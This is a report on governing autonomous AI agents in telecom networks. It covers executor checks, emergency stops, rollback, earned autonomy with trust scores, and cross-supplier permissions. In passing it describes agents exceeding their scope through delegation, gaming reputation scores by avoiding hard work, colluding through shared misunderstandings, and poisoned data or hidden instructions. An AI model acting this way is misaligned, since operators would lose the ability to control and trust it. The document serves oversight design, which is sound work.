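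| Executor | Average time to first permitted action | Safe actions run | Unsafe actions run | Unsafe share of actions run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract | 1.34 s | 463 | 14 | 2.98% |
| Same decisions, but always fetches all evidence | 1.84 s | 463 | 14 | 2.98% |
| Same safety rules, but risk depends only on action type | 1.51 s | 436 | 13 | 2.92% |
| Runs commands without these checks | 0.01 s | 968 | 32 | 3.18% |

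Fetching evidence only when necessary cut the time by 27% and the control traffic per action by 54%. These efficiency gains are the paper's main results, and its evidence on safety is much weaker. The executor without checks ran almost everything, so 3.18% is close to the unsafe share of all proposals. The contract avoided 18 unsafe actions per 1,000 proposals but also blocked 505 safe ones. Rejecting about half the proposals at random would have avoided almost as many unsafe actions.

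The researchers caution against comparing these two executors' unsafe rates, because they ran different sets of actions. Whether an action was harmful in the simulation also didn't depend on the contract's risk score. The contract might do better on a real network if old data and conflicts caused more of the harm there. The verifiers seemed useful for slice protection, where removing them raised the unsafe rate by about 1.5 percentage points, but removing them made no difference for energy saving.

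In a separate test, the researchers gave the executor 5,000 commands based on outdated data in each simulation, and it rejected all of them. This confirms that the software applies its rule, but each command includes the age of its data, and the test didn't cover false dates. The system that supplies the data should add the time, so that an agent can't make old data look fresh by mistake.

The contract also omits the recheck that should follow human approval. If the verifiers disagree and an engineer takes six minutes to decide, data that was fresh at the start will be far older than the 30-second limit.

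### Limits for fast control loops

The contract is meant for decisions that take seconds or minutes. It takes 1.34 seconds on average, which is longer than a cycle of the radio network's fast loops, so those loops need a simpler check.

The fast controller checks Sharma's limits locally. They might, for example, let it set a cell's power between 37 and 43 dBm and change it by no more than 1 decibel per second. An action outside the limits may be out of date by the time the slower controller has checked it, so in practice the slower controller may have to respond with new limits.

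These loops run without validation by other agents, a test on a digital twin or a full search for conflicts with other controllers. Harmful patterns can also build up before the system detects them. If the system takes five seconds to detect that the power is oscillating, a loop that runs every 10 milliseconds could already have made 500 changes, each within its limits.

The limits can also go out of date. A minimum of 37 dBm might be enough only while a neighbouring cell is working. If that cell failed, the controller could keep lowering the power and leave a gap in coverage until new limits arrived. Each set of limits should expire after a short time, and the controller should then return to a fixed safe setting, much as a Simplex system switches to its simpler controller. The controller could also count how often it has recently reversed its changes, which takes little computing time and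 would catch some oscillations before they spread.

### Stopping an agent

The NGMN Alliance calls for a kill-switch that engineers can use at any time and that also works automatically. Its triggers could include poor network performance, runaway behaviour by an agent or a security breach. The alliance gives no values for these triggers.

An automatic trigger for stopping an agent needs to distinguish damage done by the agent from damage with other causes, so it should check whether the decline followed the agent's own changes. A storm can make every performance indicator worse while the repair agents are working properly, and stopping them would prolong the outage. A security breach justifies a quicker stop, since a compromised agent may do more harm with each action.

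According to Wu, operators mostly have crude ways to stop an agent, such as ending its process, revoking its access key or blocking its connection. These methods can be effective, but they don't save the agent's work or leave a record, and they can't block just one type of action. Some software for building agents can pause them, but only through its own code. No standard interface lets an outside system order a pause and receive a guaranteed response.

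Stopping an agent abruptly can itself disrupt service. If an operator kills an energy-saving agent at four in the morning, the cells it has put to sleep may stay off when traffic rises later that morning. An agent that loses its access halfway through moving subscribers to another server can neither finish the move nor reverse it.

The alliance therefore requires an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs. But an agent that has stopped responding can't shut itself down. Ma and colleagues require emergency signals to work through a separate channel that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

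An operator could meet both requirements by first using a control outside the agent to block its new commands. A separate program would then complete or reverse unfinished changes, and hand continuing duties, such as waking the cells, to an engineer or a rule-based system. It would end the agent's process after those steps.

Many problems don't require stopping the agent completely. The responses below come from the requirements in the same draft, but the examples of when to use them are invented.

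| Response | What happens | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The agent continues with a clearer goal or an added constraint | It is looking for a fault in the wrong district |
| Restrict | The agent can read data but no longer change settings | Its recent diagnoses look unreliable |
| Pause | The agent stops and the system keeps its work | An engineer needs to examine an unusual plan |
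| Hard stop | The agent's task ends, but its changes remain | The repair succeeded, but the agent keeps running tests |
| Hard stop with rollback | The task ends and the system reverses its changes | The changes are making the network unstable |

The requirements don't specify what happens to work that an agent has passed to other agents. If an engineer stops a supervisory agent, the radio and core agents might continue with repairs that nobody is coordinating. The stop signal should reach them too, though one may be able to pause safely while another has to finish moving subscribers first.

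### Undoing a chain of changes

Ma and colleagues require several levels of rollback and recommend three. Rolling back a step reverses only the part that failed. For example, if a configuration script on a new device is faulty, the rollback reverses the script's changes but keeps the software already downloaded. Rolling back a task reverses everything done since the task began, such as a half-built service on several devices. Rolling back a context reverses several related tasks, such as three repairs based on the same mistaken diagnosis.

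The draft doesn't specify the order in which to reverse changes by different agents, and the obvious order, latest first, can be wrong. Suppose one agent switches off cell A, and five minutes later another raises the power of neighbouring cell B to fill the gap. An engineer then decides that cell A should have stayed on. If the system lowers cell B's power while cell A is still off, some callers lose their signal. It should restart cell A, wait until the cell is working and then lower cell B's power.

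A rollback is itself a change to the network and carries its own risks. If there is time, the system should test the rollback on a digital twin and apply the usual approval rules. When delay would do more harm, it can use a rollback sequence that engineers have approved in advance.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole configuration avoids working out the order in which to undo changes, but it may erase unrelated work. If an engineer fixed a security flaw after the system saved the copy, the rollback would bring the flaw back. The system needs a record of who made each change and which later changes depend on it.

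The rollback reference in the executor's contract solves only part of this problem. The executor checks it before making the change, but another agent may later alter the same equipment and make the rollback procedure unsafe. Liu and colleagues say their check doesn't prove that the equipment can physically recover. The system should check the reference again whenever a later change affects the same resources.

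A rollback can also start a cycle. If it restores the original fault, the agent may detect the fault and make the same bad repair again. The system should block that repair until someone has reviewed it.

### Changes that nobody can reverse

Switching a cell back on restores its coverage but can't undo the harm from an emergency call that failed while it was off. Labelling a change "reversible" means only that the setting can be restored, so an operator should also consider how much damage the change could do before a rollback finishes.

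Some changes remove the means of reversing them. For example, a wrong address on a router can cut the connection engineers use to manage it. A timer can protect against this by restoring the old settings unless the management system confirms within a few minutes that it can still connect. The timer must run on the router itself, because an outside system would lose contact at the same moment.

Other changes, such as permanently deleting data or sending it to an outsider, can't be undone by technical means. The operator can back up data that might be deleted, but it can't recall data that has been disclosed. Such actions need a strict check beforehand and should affect as little as possible at first. Belter and Głąbowski write that how to classify actions by reversibility, and how to efficiently reverse the difficult ones, are open research problems.

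### What a supervisor must be able to see and correct

An engineer choosing between a pause and a rollback needs to know what the agent has done and why. Wu finds that common monitoring tools show how a program ran but don't record an agent's reasoning or confidence. Ma and colleagues would require a record of the agent's plan, the evidence it used, each configuration change and the network's response. A log that can't be altered would help engineers trace a failure to a misunderstood goal, faulty reasoning or a tool. The confidence scores in this record would need calibration.

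The draft also requires limits on when an agent may work and which individual settings it may change. Operators must be able to reserve some operations for human approval and tighten an agent's permissions as network conditions change. But the draft makes the agent responsible for checking that its data is fresh and that its configuration matches the goal. An operator should have separate software repeat both checks, for the same reason the emergency stop can't depend on the agent.

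When an agent passes a decision to an engineer, the system must preserve the agent's work and reasoning so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. The engineer can then clarify the goal, add a constraint, correct the agent's information or edit the pending change. For instance, if the agent has missed a cell failure, correcting its map of the network may be enough for it to revise the repair.

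Ma and colleagues posted the current version of these requirements on 19 July 2026. They deliberately left the choice of protocol and data format for later, so two suppliers could meet every requirement and still sell agents that require different stop commands.

The draft also lets engineers give commands in ordinary language, which the management software translates into structured signals. This is convenient for explaining a mistaken diagnosis, but an emergency stop should have a dedicated button that sends a fixed signal. A slow or incorrect translation could leave the agent running while the network fails.

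## Giving an agent more autonomy or taking it back

Operators use an emergency stop when an agent has already gone wrong. In ordinary operation, they adjust its autonomy in smaller steps, based on how well it has performed. The NGMN Alliance expects operators to adopt Level 4 automation only if they can trust it as much as they would a skilled engineer. It wants agents to earn that trust gradually, as new engineers do.

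### Four steps towards autonomy

In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the operator Orange describes a progression in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across domains. He wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each step. The alliance expects a similar sequence, but it doesn't specify what track record an agent needs before it moves to the next step.

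*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes agents in a large cloud provider's network. An agent there gains more autonomy only after it has met thresholds on five measures for a minimum period. The measures are the share of incidents it resolves correctly, its repair time, its unnecessary or wrong actions, its rollbacks, and how often engineers overrule it. The paper gives no values for the thresholds.

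The next table applies these ideas to a telecom network. The evidence and the triggers are suggestions, not an industry standard.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to reach it | Reason to take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Diagnose faults and suggest repairs that engineers carry out | Correct diagnoses of past faults with known causes | Engineers waste time on wrong suggestions |
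| Act with approval | Carry out a repair once an engineer approves it | Advice that matches engineers' independent diagnoses of live faults | Engineers reject or correct more proposals than the limit allows |
| Act within limits | Make listed changes alone in one domain | Few corrections, working rollbacks and a long enough clean record for each type of change | A breach of a hard rule, or a rise in rollbacks or unnecessary repairs |
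| Act across domains | Coordinate repairs by several domain agents | Good records in each domain, and correct decisions in simulated conflicts between domains | A repair in one domain causes a fault in another |

An agent can be at different steps for different tasks. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a general framework for AI agents, grants autonomy one skill at a time, and the cloud system demotes an agent within one category of incident. An agent that reliably restarts failed programs could therefore do that without approval but still need approval to change a cell's power.

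Demotion is automatic in both designs, but *The Digital Apprentice* records an explicit human authorisation for promotion. Treating promotion more cautiously makes sense, because an unnecessary demotion mostly wastes time, while a premature promotion can cause an outage.

The framework measures an agent's performance by its correction rate, the share of outputs in a consecutive series that a person had to correct. If engineers correct 6 of 200 proposed repairs, the rate is 3%. The agent loses autonomy for a skill if its correction rate for that skill exceeds a limit, or if an unfamiliar situation makes the agent's uncertainty too high.

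The window must be long enough that an agent rarely exceeds the limit by chance. An agent with a true correction rate of 3% would exceed a 5% limit in about 8% of windows of 100 outputs, but in fewer than 1% of windows of 500. The longer window would also take longer to reveal a real decline, so a serious failure should trigger demotion at once.

Demoting an agent moves its work to people, sometimes at a bad time. If the overall failure rate spikes, the cloud system can put every agent back into advisory mode. If a telecom operator did this during a storm, when its agents were making 500 repairs a day on their own, engineers would have to make all of those repairs themselves. The operator should therefore know in advance which repairs it would postpone.

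A promotion should also change specific permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes each level of autonomy as a contract that lists permitted tools, required evidence, checks, rollout and audit duties, and criteria for success. An agent with limited power to make changes must supply the exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence that a rollback will work. The contract also requires a staged rollout, a signed record and observation afterwards.

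Besides the supervised mode described earlier, the NGMN Alliance suggests a canary mode, where an agent acts on a small part of the network first. An energy-saving agent might control 20 cells with overlapping coverage before it controls 2,000.

### Trust scores and reputation records

The alliance wants each agent to have a trust score that rises and falls with its performance. It suggests measuring the accuracy of the agent's decisions, the share of its changes that succeed, and its rate of false positives, such as false alarms about faults. The system would adjust the score and the agent's responsibilities while the agent works, and later audits would update the agent's standing.

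The alliance also proposes a reputation record. A new agent starts with a baseline reputation and receives credentials that tie it to its history, so its identity must stay the same throughout its life. The record shows what the agent committed to do and whether others report that it did so. The scores cover several dimensions, combine weighted ratings from different roles and give older evidence less weight.

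The agent then gains or loses privileges as its score crosses tiered thresholds. In an invented example, an agent might need a score of 70 to read live data, 85 to change one cell and 95 to change a whole district. If its score fell from 96 to 90, it could no longer change the whole district but could still change single cells. The alliance does not specify threshold values, weights or a rate of decay.

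Time decay can make a large difference. Suppose an agent made 1,000 changes 60 days ago and 50 failed, then made 1,000 today and ten failed. Its plain failure rate is 3%. If evidence loses half its weight every 30 days, the older changes count for only a quarter, and the rate falls to 1.8%:

(0.25 × 50 + 10) / (0.25 × 1,000 + 1,000) = 1.8%

This is fair if the agent has improved, but serious failures shouldn't fade in the same way. If an agent switched off the last emergency cell and nobody fixed the cause, the danger is just as great 60 days later.

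*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) gives more detailed rules for moving between levels of trust. It rates the tools that agents use rather than the agents. In its example, a faulty model update makes one supplier's tool recommend antenna and power settings outside the approved range. The supplier restricts the tool in its own systems, but another supplier's agent is not notified and keeps following the tool's recommendations.

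The design would notify every management system whose agents use the tool. A restricted tool must pass through a monitored period before it can return to full trust. The loss of trust also spreads to dependent tools and agents, but by less at each step. For example, a drop of 40 points might become 20 for an agent that relies on the tool and 10 for the next agent along. Because demotion alone doesn't repair the damage, the system then looks back over a set period to find services that the tool influenced while it was unreliable.

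Three Ericsson employees wrote the paper and have evaluated its design only in simulation. They prove that the design's rules don't let a tool jump from restricted to full trust. The proof doesn't show that the evidence used to set a tool's trust level is correct, and a fully trusted tool whose drift went undetected would keep that trust.

### How much a clean record proves

The 3/n rule used earlier to calibrate thresholds also shows how much a clean record proves, and it follows from a short calculation. If an agent fails with probability p on each action, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

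(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Therefore, 300 clean changes support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. An agent that makes ten comparable changes a day would need a month to support the 1% claim and ten months to support the 0.1% claim.

A failure doesn't make the claim impossible, but it raises the number of changes required.

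| Failures so far | Changes needed to support "below 1%" | Changes needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

An operator shouldn't reset the count after each failure and promote the agent at its first run of 300 successes. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time would produce such a run after about 6,100 changes on average, or two months at 100 changes a day, and the operator would then wrongly believe that it fails less than 1% of the time. *The Digital Apprentice* uses non-overlapping windows for promotion, which gives an agent fewer chances to pass by luck, but the operator should still consider earlier windows.

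The calculation also assumes that the actions are comparable and independent. If an agent applies one configuration template to 300 cells overnight, the result is closer to one test than to 300, because a hidden flaw in the template could affect every cell on the first busy morning.

Published results often omit the number of actions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults alone. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of those repairs visibly affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of unnecessary repairs. If there were 300, the rate of visible harm from them could still be 1%, but if there were 30,000, it would be below 0.01%.

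### Where the record stops applying

An agent's record mostly covers what it does most often. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 changes without a failure, but 2,990 were small power adjustments and only ten were cell shutdowns. Its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.1% for power adjustments and 26% for shutdowns. (The second figure comes from the exact formula because 3/n is inaccurate for so few changes.) Giving the agent more autonomy for both tasks based on the total of 3,000 would be a mistake.

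New conditions cause a similar problem. An agent's record from a quiet summer is weak evidence of how it will perform in a winter storm, when many cells fail together and some measurements stop arriving. Demoting the agent in unfamiliar situations, as in *The Digital Apprentice*, could return it to supervision before it makes a mistake. But this works only if the system recognises that the situation is new. A detector that examines only traffic might not distinguish the idle emergency cell from any other idle cell.

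An updated model is in effect a new agent. Tests by Liu, Xie and colleagues showed that even switching on a model's reasoning mode can make it less reliable. The operator should attach each score to a specific version of the model, its instructions and its tools. When a new version goes back to shadow mode, the old score is a reason to expect a good result, but the new version still needs its own score.

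An agent's success rate under human review also overstates how well it would do alone. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 repairs and engineers reject 20 harmful ones. Of the 980 that go ahead, two fail, a rate of 0.2%. Without the engineers, 22 of the 1,000 would have failed, or 2.2%. An operator that relied on the first figure when promoting the agent would see about 11 times as many failures as it expected.

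The operator should therefore count rejected and corrected proposals against the agent, as the correction rate does. But the correction rate also falls if reviewers approve proposals without reading them, which makes the agent appear to have improved. Before giving the agent more autonomy, the operator should check a sample of approved proposals. It should also plant errors in some proposals and measure how many the reviewers catch.

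Reviewers may also keep the hardest cases for themselves. If engineers take over whenever a fault looks unusual, the agent's record will contain few unusual faults. The operator could have the agent diagnose those faults without acting on them, then compare its diagnoses with what the engineers found.

### How a score can mislead

An agent given easier work can have a higher overall success rate than a better agent. In this invented example, agent B succeeds more often than agent A at both tasks but has a lower success rate overall.

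| | Program restarts | Cross-domain faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 891 of 900 (99%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 951 of 1,000 (95.1%) |
| Agent B | 498 of 500 (99.6%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 898 of 1,000 (89.8%) |

If the threshold for more autonomy were 95%, agent A would gain it and agent B wouldn't. The supervisory agent might also start sending difficult faults to agent A, which is less able to repair them. Comparing agents on the same kinds of task avoids this error. It also removes an incentive to protect a score by avoiding difficult work.

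A record of kept commitments has a related weakness, because it rewards cautious promises. An agent that promises to restore service within an hour and takes 50 minutes scores better than one that promises 10 minutes and takes 12, even though the second is much faster. The operator should set the targets itself or measure the result separately from the promise.

A low number of false alarms can mislead in the same way, because an agent that never reports a fault never raises a false alarm. The operator also needs to count missed faults, which aren't listed separately in the alliance's three example measures.

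Ratings by other agents are useful because the agent that requested a repair can report whether it received one. But agents built on the same model may share a misunderstanding and rate each other's wrong answers highly. Agents with different goals may be too harsh. For example, an agent responsible for call quality could rate an energy-saving agent poorly for following the operator's policy. Test calls and measured service quality should therefore count for more than the agents' ratings.

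Even accurate ratings can hide a weakness when the system combines them into one number. If emergency work made up a tenth of the total, an agent that scores 99 on broadband cells and 70 on emergency slices would average 96.1 and qualify for a tier with a threshold of 95. Because the alliance's reputation scores have several dimensions, the system could instead require a minimum score on the work that each privilege covers, so that good results elsewhere couldn't compensate.

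### Certifying an agent that keeps learning

The alliance wants operators to test agents in a sandbox before deployment and suggests certification for critical changes. It also wants agents to adapt, but warns that an agent that passed a certification may fail it after learning. It reports that the industry is still debating whether agents should modify their own behaviour in live operation, how to measure trustworthiness, and whether to introduce a "driver's license" for agents.

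An agent that never learns will slowly become less accurate, because the network changes as operators add cells, replace equipment and sell new services. It may also repeat a mistake that it could have learned to avoid from its own records.

The objection to certifying an agent is that the certificate describes only the version the examiners tested. Human drivers also keep learning after their test, but their driving rarely changes suddenly. One update can change every copy of an agent at once, so a new flaw could appear across the whole network. Changes to an agent's memory or repair procedures can alter its behaviour even if nobody retrains the model.

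In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, agents at the top level of autonomy refine their own procedures. Playbooks, the written repair procedures, must first give correct results on historical data. This check can catch a procedure that fails on known faults. But past data doesn't show how the network would have responded to a repair that nobody tried, so a new kind of repair also needs a simulation or a supervised trial.

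An operator could treat everything an agent learns as a software release. The agent would collect lessons from live work but keep running its certified version until a new one had passed the tests. This would keep the certificate meaningful, but the process would be slow. An agent that needs 300 clean changes and makes ten a day would take a month to qualify. If it were updated every week and had to restart the count each time, it would never leave supervision.

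Updating agents less often would solve this problem, as would using lighter tests for small updates. But it is hard to tell which updates are small, since a minor edit to an agent's instructions might affect many of its decisions. An untested version therefore shouldn't inherit permission to make network changes that are hard to reverse.

The alliance finds that the industry lacks detailed frameworks for certifying agents and giving them more responsibility. TM Forum's AI-Native Blueprint project covers parts of the problem, including sandbox tests and what to do when an agent's behaviour drifts. Without a common scheme, one operator's "certified" agent may have passed much weaker tests than another's.

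### What operators let agents do in 2026

Most operators still give agents little autonomy. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Ai, gli agenti nelle reti, ecco le telco pioniere* reports that at 54% of the 50 operators TeckNexus follows, people still carry out the actions that agents recommend. Another 42% let agents complete routine tasks alone and involve people only in exceptions. TeckNexus could independently verify greater autonomy at only one operator.

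These figures cover agents throughout the business, including customer service, so they don't show that 42% of operators let agents change a live network. TelecomTV's AI-Native Telco Index suggests that far fewer do. The index covers 56 operators and uses evidence published by 30 June 2026 (TelecomTV, *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*, 2026). *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) reports that the index shows few genuinely agentic systems in production. The index can miss systems that operators keep private, but operators have more reason to announce such systems than to hide them.

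Tom Foottit of the equipment maker Cisco describes similar caution among the company's customers. In another instalment of RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network*, he says most of them want to validate a recommendation before they apply it.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent is one of the clearest examples of live use. The company announced in November 2025 that it was in operation (*AI agents for mobile network*, 2025). One agent searches public sources for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and recommends measures, and a third reallocates resources or adjusts settings.

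The company says work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. It describes the agent as acting autonomously but also as supporting its engineers, so it is unclear when a person must approve a change. An outsider can't judge from the time saved whether the agent should have more autonomy, and would need to know how many changes it made alone and how many failed.

Rakuten Mobile's control room has also reached Level 4, according to its affiliate Rakuten Symphony. In TelecomTV's *Rakuten Symphony on the real journey to Level 4 autonomy* (September 2026), Gaurav Jain of Rakuten Symphony raises concerns that the system uses many tokens, the units of text a language model processes, and that the available models are "only up to 80%". If that figure refers to accuracy, it would be far too low for most unsupervised changes.

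Verizon's live use is narrower. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that an application Verizon developed has removed manual work from handovers between radio technologies on its fixed wireless service. The application runs on an Ericsson controller that Verizon plans to deploy across the United States this year. Verizon has yet to test and deploy several others, including ones that detect unusual cell behaviour and explain its cause. Removing a manual step doesn't show that the software plans or reasons like the agents in the alliance's examples.

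GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) reports that Vodafone was assessed at Level 3.4 for handling faults and incidents across domains, using TM Forum's method. Level 4 remains a long-term goal. In June, Vodafone (2026) published a framework with Google Cloud and TM Forum that describes how networks could optimise themselves, but it is industry guidance and not evidence of live use. Ensarguet's four steps at Orange also describe a path rather than a deployment.

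Some executives doubt that networks will become fully autonomous. In a February 2026 press release (Questex, 2026), John Keib of Google Fiber says he doesn't know whether the industry will ever reach Level 5 and calls Level 4 "the reach goal". Gary Smith, head of the equipment maker Ciena, expects the core management of networks to remain deterministic for the foreseeable future. On that view, an agent could earn more freedom to diagnose faults and propose repairs, while software with fixed rules would still control the most critical changes.

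## Identity, authority and responsibility across agents and suppliers

An operator can widen or narrow an agent's autonomy only if it knows which agent made each change. That is easy to tell when one supplier's agent does the whole job. But large operators buy from several suppliers, so a repair may pass between agents with different logins, logs and rules.

A trust framework is a set of rules and records for these hand-offs. It has to establish, for every action, which agent is acting, on whose authority, within what scope, and who is responsible for the result.

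### One repair, three suppliers

In this invented example, callers near a railway station report bad interference. An engineer asks a supervisory agent from supplier A to fix it by 14:30 and allows changes only to cells 11, 12 and 13. The supervisory agent passes the work to a radio agent from supplier B, which finds that cell 12 is interfering with neighbouring cells. The radio agent then asks a power-control agent from supplier C to lower that cell's power by up to 3 decibels.

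| Agent | What it must prove before acting | What it must show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory agent (A) | The engineer gave it this task, these three cells and this deadline | Which agent it chose, what it asked for and whether calls improved |
| Radio agent (B) | Supplier A's agent passed it the task, and its role includes diagnosing these cells | The measurements that point to cell 12 and the tools it used |
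| Power-control agent (C) | The request goes back to the engineer, covers cell 12 and allows a cut of up to 3 decibels | The old and new power values and the time of the change |

The system that controls the equipment should check this whole chain. If it checks only that supplier C's agent has a valid login, it can't distinguish a change the engineer wanted from one the agent made up.

The agents must also interpret the request the same way. Suppose the radio agent sends the number 3, meaning "lower the power by 3 decibels", and supplier C's agent reads it as "set the power to 3 dBm". A cell transmitting at 43 dBm would drop to a ten-thousandth of its power, even though every identity check had passed. The NGMN Alliance counts the lack of shared definitions among the main obstacles to combining several suppliers' agents. It notes that even the data models of 3GPP and TM Forum can differ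 in naming and scope.

### Permissions that expire with the task

The alliance's design separates an agent's identity from its permissions. The identity stays the same so that the agent's reputation record remains valid. The system grants permissions just before the agent needs them, a timer ends them, and none should remain once the activity is over.

Before acting, the agent must break its goal into specific technical actions and prove that it has the right to perform each one. At the station, "fix the interference" would become "read measurements from three cells" and "lower the power of cell 12". Restarting cell 12 isn't on the list, so the agent couldn't do it even if its software supported it.

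Delegation can let an agent exceed these limits. Suppose supplier C's agent has a permanent login for all 5,000 cells in the region, and the equipment checks only that login. The supervisory agent, which is allowed to change only three cells, could then change any of them by asking supplier C's agent to do it. Security engineers would call supplier C's agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of an agent that lacks them.

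The usual remedy is to allow only what the request and the agent's own role both permit:

allowed actions = actions the request permits ∩ actions the agent's role permits

The symbol ∩ means only the items on both lists. If the request covers three cells and the agent's role covers power changes, the agent can change the power of those three cells and nothing else. The list can shrink when another agent joins the chain, but it can't grow. The alliance asks that every agent have the least privilege it needs, but gives no rule for combining permissions along a chain.

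Even this rule doesn't limit the combined change. If the radio agent passed its request to two power-control agents, each could lower cell 12 by 3 decibels, for a total of 6. To prevent this, the system would have to keep one running total for the original task.

A stolen credential that expires after ten minutes is useless the next day, which is a strong reason to keep permissions short-lived. But a permission may expire before the agent needs to undo a change. If callers lose their signal at 14:40, the power-control agent may no longer be allowed to restore the old value. The operator could issue a separate permission that covers only this reversal and ends when someone confirms that service has recovered.

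The alliance also wants agents to agree in advance on how they will prove that a message came from its stated sender, that nobody altered it and that the result is genuine. A catalogue would list each agent's role, skills and version, and the operator would have to authenticate the entries, because otherwise an impostor could register as a radio agent and be given tasks.

These are operators' requirements, and the alliance reports no tests of them. It finds that there is no standard framework yet for managing agents' identity and authorisation across domains.

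### Trust between automated control loops

A valid identity doesn't help if someone has tampered with the data an agent relies on. ETSI, the European telecom standards body, examines this danger in *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026), which lists what an attacker could do at each stage of a closed loop, the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting described earlier.

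| Stage | Example of an attack | Possible effect at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Change performance data or logs | The radio agent blames the wrong cell |
| Analysis | Change the condition that raises an alarm | Nobody notices the interference |
| Decision | Insert false examples into a model's training data | The agent learns to choose a harmful repair |
| Execution | Change the inventory of equipment | The command reaches the wrong cell |

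The station effects are invented. In all four cases, the agents could have valid identities and stay within their permissions.

The risk increases when a loop crosses domains, because it might collect data in a poorly protected domain and use it to change equipment in a well-protected one. If the data were false, the second domain's own defences wouldn't reveal it.

ETSI also distinguishes loops that an operator assembles on demand from those a supplier delivers ready-made. An on-demand loop can combine parts from several suppliers, and an attacker who learns how the parts exchange data may find a weakness between them. A ready-made loop can bring in vulnerabilities from outside the operator's framework. The operator can inspect the connections in a loop it assembles, but may have to rely on the supplier's description of a ready-made one.

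ETSI proposes three groups of remedies for loops that work together, covering how loops establish trust in one another, who may access a loop, and which of its functions other loops can see. The controls on access and visibility have to be updated as things change. If the operator withdraws a loop's right to see certain data but doesn't change the configuration, the data remains exposed.

The document is a Group Report, which is a study and not a binding specification. It calls its solutions and requirements "potential", so a supplier can't yet claim that its product conforms to them.

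### Checking and recording each action

TM Forum's project *Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks* aims to show more directly who acted and with what authority. It is a Catalyst, a joint demonstration by member companies. "Zero trust" means that the system checks every request, even one from an agent already inside the network. The design has four parts.

| Part | What it does | At the station |
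|---|---|---|
| Identity | Lets only approved agents operate | An impostor can't pose as supplier B's radio agent |
| Policy | Checks each action against set limits | The system refuses a change to cell 14 |
| Observability | Shows how agents behave across the whole chain | The engineer can see that supplier C's agent made the change |
| Evidence | Keeps proof of critical decisions | An auditor can later establish who asked for the change |

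Some checks happen before an agent starts work and others while it runs. Connections between agents also pass through a controlled layer, which should make it harder for a compromised agent to move from one system to another. The project's targets include "scope creep" and hidden instructions in an agent's input.

The team demonstrated identity checks, policy enforcement and evidence collection at TM Forum's DTW Ignite event in 2026, where the project won an award. TM Forum both runs the project and gave the award, so the award is weak evidence of how well the design works. TM Forum has published no measurements from the demonstration, such as how many forbidden actions the system blocked or how much delay the checks added. The team is still drafting the documents that would let other companies reuse the design.

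The project aims to bring agents into "governed production in hours". That may be enough time to verify an agent's identity and set its limits, but not nearly enough to show that the agent is reliable.

### A trusted agent with a faulty tool

An agent can have a good record and still cause damage because one of its tools has gone wrong. This is the problem that Sharma and colleagues address with their design for sharing the trust status of tools between suppliers. They calculate a tool's trust score from five penalties, each between 0 and 100:

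trust score = 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅)

The penalties (p) measure how far the tool's recommendations have drifted from approved settings, whether it has touched equipment outside its scope, how much network performance fell after its changes, how often it contradicts itself, and how many recent anomalies it has had. The weights (w) add up to 1, and the operator can change them.

In the earlier example of the faulty update, the tool's drift penalty rises to 60. With a weight of 0.3, this lowers the score by 18 points, from 100 to 82. A drop in network performance and an anomaly subtract another 10 and 3 points, leaving the score at 69, just below the minimum of 70 for a trusted tool.

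| State | Score that leads to it | What the tool may do | Shortest time before the next step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 80 or more, after 14 days without anomalies | Everything in its role | None |
| Monitored | Below 70 | Everything in its role, under closer observation | 24 hours |
| Restricted | Below 50 | Read data only | 4 hours |
| Revoked | Below 20 | Nothing | Not applicable |

A new tool first spends at least seven days in a learning state. The operator must approve any move up from the restricted or revoked state. Repeated revocations lengthen the new learning period from seven days to 14, 28 and finally 56.

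The waiting times stop a brief disturbance from disabling a useful tool, but they are long for a live network. If a trusted tool's score fell to zero, the tool could keep changing settings for 24 hours and would keep some access for at least 28 hours. The operator can skip the waits by changing the thresholds, but needs a separate emergency stop for a dangerous tool.

A tool can also remain trusted after a single serious mistake. When several penalties come from one action on the same equipment, the system counts only the largest, so that the tool doesn't lose points repeatedly for one cause. The largest default weight is 0.3, so one action can lower the score by at most 30 points. A tool with a perfect score would fall to 70 and remain trusted, even if it had recommended switching off an area's only emergency cell and the cell had gone down. The hard rule that protects this cell is therefore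 still necessary.

### One score, several meanings

Suppliers may also disagree about what a score means. Sharma and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for critical services and looser ones for ordinary sensors and meters. With their suggested values, a score of 65 can mean three different things, depending on which thresholds apply.

| Thresholds | Monitored below | Restricted below | What a falling score of 65 leads to |
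|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85 | 70 | Restricted, after the 24-hour wait |
| Default | 70 | 50 | Monitored |
| Loose | 60 | 40 | Still trusted |

An agent that received only the score wouldn't know whether to stop using the tool, so in this design agents act on the state and treat the score as background information. The state "restricted" means "read only", whichever supplier announces it.

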